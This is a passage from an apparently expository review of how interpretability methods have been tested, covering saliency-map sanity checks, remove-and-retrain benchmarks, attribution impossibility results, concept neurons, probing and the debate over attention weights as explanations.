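Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture and randomized the network from the bottom up. The averaging worsened the results of gradient-based methods most, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so such noise seems to explain a fairly small part of the differences.

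Their other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into a histogram and calculates the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. The new ranking is also hard to trust, because in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP came out slightly below a control that assigns scores at random. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Over their 16 combinations of data, network and methods, the original test averaged 0.61, the smoothed version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65.

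The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was fully random, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. This weakens the 2018 conclusion considerably, and rankings based on how much a map changes are unreliable. But none of these critics disputes that a map must depend on the model it explains. The finding that guided backpropagation and several related methods produce maps that depend little on the later layers or the chosen class also holds, because separate mathematics and code support it.

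Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by making the labels compete and setting some pixels to zero, and said only that the change "possibly" improved the maps. A pass can also be hard to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports mostly low correlations between maps before and after randomization, but the correlation was 0.92 when only the fourth layer was randomized. The method may be missing what that layer does, or the network may hardly depend on it.

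### Removing pixels and retraining

A simple way to test a map is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and see whether accuracy falls. But Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that accuracy may fall just because a picture full of holes is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training new networks on pictures that already had the holes. Their benchmark is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

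The researchers first made a map for every training and test picture in ImageNet and two other large collections, one of bird photographs and one of food photographs. They replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that the map ranked highest with the average colour, trained five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measured their accuracy on altered test pictures. As controls, they repeated this with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by an edge filter. If a map is useful, replacing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than either control does.

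With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on all three collections and at every level. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, but two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those scores.

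Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without averaging, made them slightly better than random. Squaring changes the order of the pixels only by removing plus and minus signs, so part of the original failure came from ranking strongly negative pixels as unimportant. A map read by the size of its scores, regardless of sign, is a somewhat better guide than the headline result suggests.

A good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a bad one. If accuracy drops well below the random control, the removed pixels were probably informative. If it doesn't, the original network may still have used those pixels, while the retrained network learned to get the same information from neighbouring ones. The retrained network could also recognise the object from the shape of the removed area, since removing the outline of a bird may leave a bird-shaped gap.

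Later studies used ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, because retraining on it requires less computation. Both *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients did poorly. In the 2021 study, retrained networks kept their accuracy until the researchers had used integrated gradients or guided backpropagation to remove 70% of the pixels. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from being blurry. When they blurred the maps from their own method, its result improved to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirmed that ROAR has a persistent bias linked to blurriness, so Grad-CAM's good results are less impressive than they look.

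### When scores are no better than guessing

The axioms described earlier are an argument for integrated gradients and also for SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs using a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two such axioms can make a method useless for predicting what happens when an input changes, which is a common use of these methods.

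The first axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline. The second, linearity, requires that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Four hypothetical models approve loans using only the applicant's income. The applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the approval probability at 50,000 minus the probability at zero.

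| Model | Approval at 0 | At 50,000 | At 55,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning 5,000 more would help. It would help under model A, hurt under model B and make no difference under model C, but income has a score of 0.4 under all three. The extra income would help as much under model D as under A, but there income has a score of zero.

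The proof extends this to models with many inputs by using models that respond to only one of them, so that linearity reduces the problem to the case above. It then keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, to give the score any desired value. The model type must be flexible enough to allow this, as ordinary ReLU networks are. For any rule that bases its answer on the score, the worst-case rate of correct detections is therefore no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than flipping a coin.

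This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show that the scores fail on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was severe, though, because it treated each pixel separately, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

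Proponents and critics of integrated gradients are partly answering different questions. Sundararajan and colleagues counted a gradient of zero for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as a failure of the plain gradient method, but zero is the right answer for someone asking about a small change in x. Treating a score for one question as the answer to the other can mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values (the scores SHAP is based on) near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival.

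Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input many times. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when an input varies by 5%. For one input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five random tries and no false alarms. For ten inputs varied together, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to exceed 90%. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical only for narrow questions, such as whether a known watermark affects the output.

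*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable. If two inputs carry the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next.

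### Trials with people

A map might help people even if its scores are imperfect. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues tested this with a network that answers questions about photographs. The network answered 62.2% of a standard test correctly, compared with 83.3% for people, and it had predictable habits, such as often answering "2" to questions that begin "How many". Crowd workers guessed whether it would answer a question correctly, or which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give.

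The workers became better at predicting the network's behaviour after seeing just 50 examples of it. Heatmaps of the image regions and words the network weighted most did not improve their predictions, and neither did showing them its confidence in its top answers.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people slightly in predicting a network's results. They asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, including six mistakes. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for those 12 pictures. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one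 extra correct answer out of 14, on a yes-or-no question where guessing gives 50%. The maps drew people's attention to specific features, but knowing what mattered in one picture apparently didn't help them much in predicting the network's result for another.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that maps may fail to help people because they look meaningful but are unrelated to the model. The small benefit in the second trial also fits a milder explanation, that an accurate explanation of one prediction still leaves out the model's general rule. For this reason, Alqaraawi and colleagues favour looking beyond explanations of single pictures.

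Looking for a flaw is a different task, and explanations clearly helped people notice the snow in the husky experiment described earlier. But snow is easy to see and suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted misleading cues in the training pictures, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. None was effective at detecting an unknown cue, especially one as hard to see as a blurred background. The saliency maps could also indicate that a model used a cue when it didn't.

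*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanations carry enough information to reveal an unknown cue. It compares explanations from models with and without the flaw. This is a fair way to measure what the explanations contain, but someone checking a single model would have no version without the flaw to compare it with.

### Heatmaps in medical imaging

Doctors have more at stake in these maps than most users. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a paper on chest X-rays, describes Grad-CAM and its predecessor as widely used because they are simple and practical. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test, but the paper doesn't give that as a reason for its popularity.

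Some medical researchers still treat a sensible-looking map as confirmation. *LungCraft*, which classifies lung tumours in CT scans, reports that its Grad-CAM maps concentrate on the marked tumours, and presents this as confirmation that the model's focus matches clinical reasoning. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps. They rated the maps' plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5 and found that 95% matched the expected area at least partly. But all 100 maps came from images the network had classified correctly, and the rating measures whether a map looks right to a doctor. Even in these images, the reviewers noted attention to irrelevant artifacts in 9% of the maps.

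*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also measured doctors' performance. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or about 29 images, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once by the second reading, so practice or memory could explain both improvements. A fairer trial would vary the order and give some readers heatmaps from a random network or an edge filter. Even if the heatmaps did help, they could have done so by pointing at suspicious spots, which would make them useful for detection but wouldn't show that they explain the network's decisions.

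## Neurons and probes said to hold a concept, 2012–2021

Saliency maps mark part of an input, while other explanations assign a meaning to part of the network, for example by saying that a neuron detects cats or that a layer encodes grammar. Two such neurons became famous, one in 2012 and one in 2017. Both findings were real, but people often drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported.

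### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could learn to detect objects without labels. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They trained it to rebuild each frame from its activations, with a penalty that kept most activations small.

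They then looked for a cat detector, using 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted a picture as a cat if the neuron's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They reported the best neuron in the network. They did the same for human faces.

| Detector | Human faces | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
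| Best neuron with random weights | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.8% |

The cat neuron was therefore wrong about one picture in four, and was ten points more accurate than always answering "no". Choosing the neuron and threshold on the test pictures inflates its accuracy, but the same selection gave the random network only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement must come from training. The evidence for faces is stronger. When Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which standard software detected a face and trained again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best simple filter.

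They also computed the picture that would activate the cat neuron most, and it looked like a blurry cat's face. The New York Times covered the work in June 2012 under the headline *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, which referred to the number of processor cores. Someone who knew only the picture and the headline would probably expect a much better detector than the neuron was. The account also became less accurate as other researchers repeated it. For example, Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper calling for more rigour, credit the cat neuron to the 2017 study that found the sentiment neuron.

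Le and colleagues compared the cat neuron to the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or thing. Their experiments showed that the cat neuron's activation correlated with the presence of cats, but they did not test whether the rest of the network used the neuron.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model processes text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, predicts the next byte, and keeps a running summary of the text in 4,096 neurons. Its training data had no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

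The researchers then ran labeled reviews through the model and trained a simple classifier on the final activations. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on a single neuron gave the right answer 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

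Unlike Le and colleagues, they also intervened on the neuron. When they fixed its value at 1 while the model generated text, the reviews were positive, and at −1 they were negative, although some included a positive sentence. They printed a handful of random samples and did not count how often the intervention worked, but the samples are good evidence that the neuron influences what the model writes.

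The claim about "almost all" of the information is less well supported. The other neurons could contain most of the same information and still add little to the sentiment neuron, just as a second thermometer in a room measures the temperature but barely improves the estimate.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with and without the neuron. These are their results for IMDB and for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short film reviews:

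| Neurons given to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

They also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron on SST. Comparing 100 neurons with one is uneven, but 100 neurons are only about 2% of the network, so the information must be spread widely.

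Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's inputs. The language model still used it, and it may have helped produce the other activations that the classifier relied on. The experiment therefore shows that other activations also carry the neuron's information about sentiment, but it does not show how the model would behave without the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos obscure this distinction when they summarize the result as a finding about the network's own ability to detect sentiment.

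"Sentiment of the review" may also be the wrong label, because the final activations seem to depend heavily on the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final activations fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used activations averaged over the whole review still scored 89.13%.

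Some of the original finding held up well. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found a strongly predictive neuron, though with positive and negative reversed. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of more recent models. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so sentiment can still be read as one number, but that number need not be the value of any one neuron. Interventions confirmed that this direction affects the models' outputs.

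### Whether selective neurons matter more

Interest in cat and sentiment neurons rested partly on an assumption that neurons with a clear preference do more of the network's work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They scored each neuron's preference for one class as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

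where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then set individual neurons, or whole feature maps in convolutional networks, to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures. If selective neurons matter more, removing them should do more damage. On MNIST digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In the later layers, and in a large ImageNet network, they found little sign of a relationship.

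Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective neurons could be misleading. They also acknowledged that their test was limited because it measured selectivity for classes such as "cat" and not for features such as curves or fur, which a network might use to recognise many classes.

Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that got the same result for single neurons but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many neurons were removed together. If several neurons do the same job, removing one will do little harm. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

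A deeper problem with removing neurons from a trained network is that the other neurons were trained with the missing one present. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this in a separate study by penalizing class selectivity during training. The resulting networks did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This is probably the best evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective neurons, though ordinary networks may still use the ones they have.

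Leavitt and Morcos also cite a claim about neurons that passed a demanding test. In *GAN Dissection* (2019), Bau and colleagues identified groups of neurons that controlled whether windows or people appeared in the pictures a network generated. Changing a group's activations changed the picture as predicted.

### One neuron with three meanings

A common way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for the final layer of the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, while those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one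 of these lists would have suggested a convincing label.

To see how common this was, the researchers made lists of ten sentences and had two annotators look for a pattern in each list. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had been chosen for their activations or at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
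|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest scores along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Random sentences seldom produced these patterns, so the patterns are not just imagined. But random combinations of neurons produced them as often as single neurons did, so a pattern in the examples that activate a neuron most is no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of meaning. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

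Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so sentences on one topic form a cluster. The sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the cluster at the edge differs between collections. The annotators also contributed to the effect. One found a pattern in about 56% of cases, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists.

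The same study found some meanings that held across all four collections of sentences. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. By chance, this should happen in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases within a single collection and, if the collections were independent, in about one in 13 million cases in all four at once. It happened in 23 to 30% of cases within a single collection and in 1.9% of cases in all four. So BERT does have directions with a stable meaning, but listing the sentences with the highest activation is a poor way to find them.

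### Images optimized to excite a neuron

Instead of searching a collection, a researcher can compute an input that excites a neuron. Le and colleagues made their cat picture this way. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the problem as

x* = arg max over images x of a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x. *Feature Visualization*, an influential 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes the usual procedure. It starts from random noise and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels, step by step, so that the activation rises. The results can be striking, but the same article also shows a neuron that responds to animal faces and to car bodies, a kind of mixture that later became a research subject in its own right.

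Even for a neuron with a single meaning, the optimized image may look nothing like the pictures that normally activate it. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron detects Gaussian noise, the static that results when every pixel is an independent draw from a bell curve. Suppose that the picture has 200 × 200 pixels, that a value of zero means middle grey, and that the neuron computes

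a(x) = 21,000 − ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₄₀₀₀₀²)

Apart from the constant, this is the logarithm of the noise's probability density, so it is a natural function for a noise detector to compute. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistics program, the sum of squares for such a draw follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are pixels. Here the mean is 40,000 and the standard deviation is about 283. Nearly every noise picture therefore has an activation close to 21,000 − 20,000 = 1,000, and pictures with much stronger contrast have negative activations. But the maximum, 21,000, comes from a plain grey square, in which every pixel is zero, and someone who saw only that picture would be unlikely to guess that the neuron detects static.

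Huszár's neuron is hypothetical, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the optimized images help people. Ten participants saw images that activate a feature map strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time when guided by optimized images. When guided by ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster.

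The optimized images were therefore informative, but less so than the researchers' simple baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider: 72% for the optimized images and 91% for the baseline. Experts did no better than lay people. Feature maps hand-picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so in this respect the published examples seem to have been fairly representative.

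Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be easy by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes of activation, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. The guide and test photographs also all came from ImageNet. The BERT study suggests that a label based on one collection may fail on another, and the 92% score doesn't show whether that would happen here.

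### Probes and what they learn by themselves

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also used probes to look for concepts in whole layers. To find out whether a language model represented parts of speech, for example, they ran sentences through it, recorded its activations for each word, and trained a small classifier, the probe, to output "noun", "verb" and so on from those activations. In many studies, researchers took high accuracy on new sentences as evidence that the model had learned grammar.

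But a probe is also a model, trained on thousands of labeled examples. Most words are usually used as only one part of speech, so if the activations merely identify the word, the probe can memorize that "table" is a noun. The knowledge of parts of speech would then be in the probe rather than the language model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same set as the real parts of speech, and kept it the same in every sentence. "Table" might always have tag 12 and "run" always tag 31. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang then compared each probe's accuracy on real and random tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

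| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally good by the usual standard. But the second is so good at memorizing that its 97.3% score is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The control shows only that this probe could have memorized the real tags, not that it did.

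The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags was about five points larger on the second. The first layer's advantage may therefore reflect how easily a probe can identify words from it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. They argued that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information a model's activations contain. They also noted that the activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. On this view, finding that a layer "contains" parts of speech is unsurprising, and the useful question is how easy they are to extract.

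### Information that is present but not used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same throughout and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the models started with rather than from training on the task.

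Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested use directly in *Amnesic Probing*, by deleting a property from BERT's activations and checking whether its predictions of missing words got worse. They first trained a linear classifier to read the property. If the classifier relies on a direction w of length 1, the following step removes it from the activations x:

x′ = x − (w · x)w

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common answer. Deleting any directions may do some harm, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

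Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from about 94% to about 62%, while the random control cut it only to about 90%. This is strong evidence that BERT uses something closely tied to parts of speech. A probe could also detect phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, but removing that information had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much removing a property would affect BERT's predictions.

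Deletion can remove other information that lies along the same directions, which would make a property look more important than it is. It also removes only what a linear classifier can read, so BERT could still be using phrase boundaries in some other form.

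## The dispute over attention weights as explanations, 2015–2026

Attention weights are part of a network's own computation, unlike heatmaps and probes, which researchers add from outside. The weights are positive numbers that add up to one, and the network uses them to average information from different words. Anyone with the model can easily read them, and from about 2015 many people took a large weight on a word to mean that the word had determined the output. In 2019, researchers tested this interpretation in three papers and reached different conclusions.

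### A weighted average of words

Early neural translation systems had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. The encoder had to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and the systems translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the decoder go back to the source sentence before writing each word.

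Their encoder is a recurrent network, which goes through the sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary along. It does this forwards and backwards, and so produces a vector hⱼ (a list of numbers) for each source word j. Before the decoder writes word i, a small scoring network gives each source position a score eᵢⱼ for how well it fits the current state of the translation. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the vectors:

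αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

For example, scores of 1.95, 0 and 0.69 have exponentials of about 7, 1 and 2, and dividing these by their total gives weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, from 17.82 to 26.75. Bahdanau and colleagues also displayed the weights as grids, with English words along one side and French words along the other. In one grid, the bright squares correctly ran backwards where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne". They read the grids as showing which source positions mattered more for each translated word. Much of the later dispute centers on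 another point they noted, that each hⱼ contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position j.

Researchers soon used attention in text classifiers too, where it gives each word one weight that can easily be shown as highlighting. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote an earlier paper's view that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit that one of them had presented it that way himself. People also used the weights to look for bias. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that checked an occupation classifier by looking at how much attention it gave to words like "she" and "he". Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption that attention explains how a model works.

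### Different weights with the same output

Simple arithmetic already gives a reason for doubt. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two quite different sets of weights give the same sum:

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

A heatmap of the first set of attention weights highlights the first word, and a heatmap of the second highlights the second word. The rest of the network receives (0.8, 0.2) either way, so its output must be the same.

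In a binary classifier, the attention weights can vary even more without changing the prediction. The last layer multiplies the weighted sum of the hidden states by a fixed vector θ, so each position t has its own score, sₜ = θ · hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores, Σ αₜsₜ. If a recurrent encoder carries the sentiment of a very negative film review into the hidden state at every position, so that each score is about −4.6, the predicted probability that the review is positive is about 0.01 for any attention weights, including random ones.

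### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace checked whether trained networks behave like this. They used ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge notes, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a recurrent encoder that reads text in both directions (a BiLSTM), with a single attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained a simple encoder in which each vector depends on only one word.

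If attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace used two, the gradient and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that about 70% of pairs agree. These are some of their averages, with one class shown for datasets that have two:

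| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anemia (discharge notes) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of each word, and gradients had known problems by 2019. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on average those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, a 2019 paper on hospital records, likewise found only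 a modest correlation between attention and gradients for recurrent models.

The second expectation was that different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed, shuffled the weights within each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was tiny for many texts, even when a single word had most of the weight. In one negative review, shuffling changed the prediction by a median of 0.006, although the model's attention had been largely on "waste", a word that seems to explain the prediction very well.

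For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. For the negative review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01.

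Patients with diabetes were an exception, because their discharge notes tend to contain a few words that nearly establish the diagnosis. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might never produce the weights they had found, and that a prediction may have several good explanations at once.

### Erasing the largest weights

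In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently gave attention an easier test. They ignored what the encoder had done to the words and asked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

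They started with models whose last attention layer assigns weights to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight generally had more effect than erasing a random one, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in 84 to 90% of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's answer. Some of these cases don't count against the weights, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and erasing one leaves the others.

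Next, they erased vectors from the largest weight downwards until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention order with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. Attention often beat the random order. But in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The test favors the gradient, because it changes weights and the gradient estimates the effect of such changes. Still, the results show that there were much shorter lists of decisive vectors than the ones attention picked out.

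Models that weigh hundreds of words directly often kept the same answer until a very large part of the text was removed. The encoder seems to be the main reason. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes only neighbouring words, answers changed much sooner. When they removed the encoder altogether, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace had also found their best correlations with the simple encoder.

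### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and the other layers learn to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this layer and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 numbers and had to preserve only one output. It would be surprising if such a search failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people who offer attention as an explanation don't claim it is the only one.

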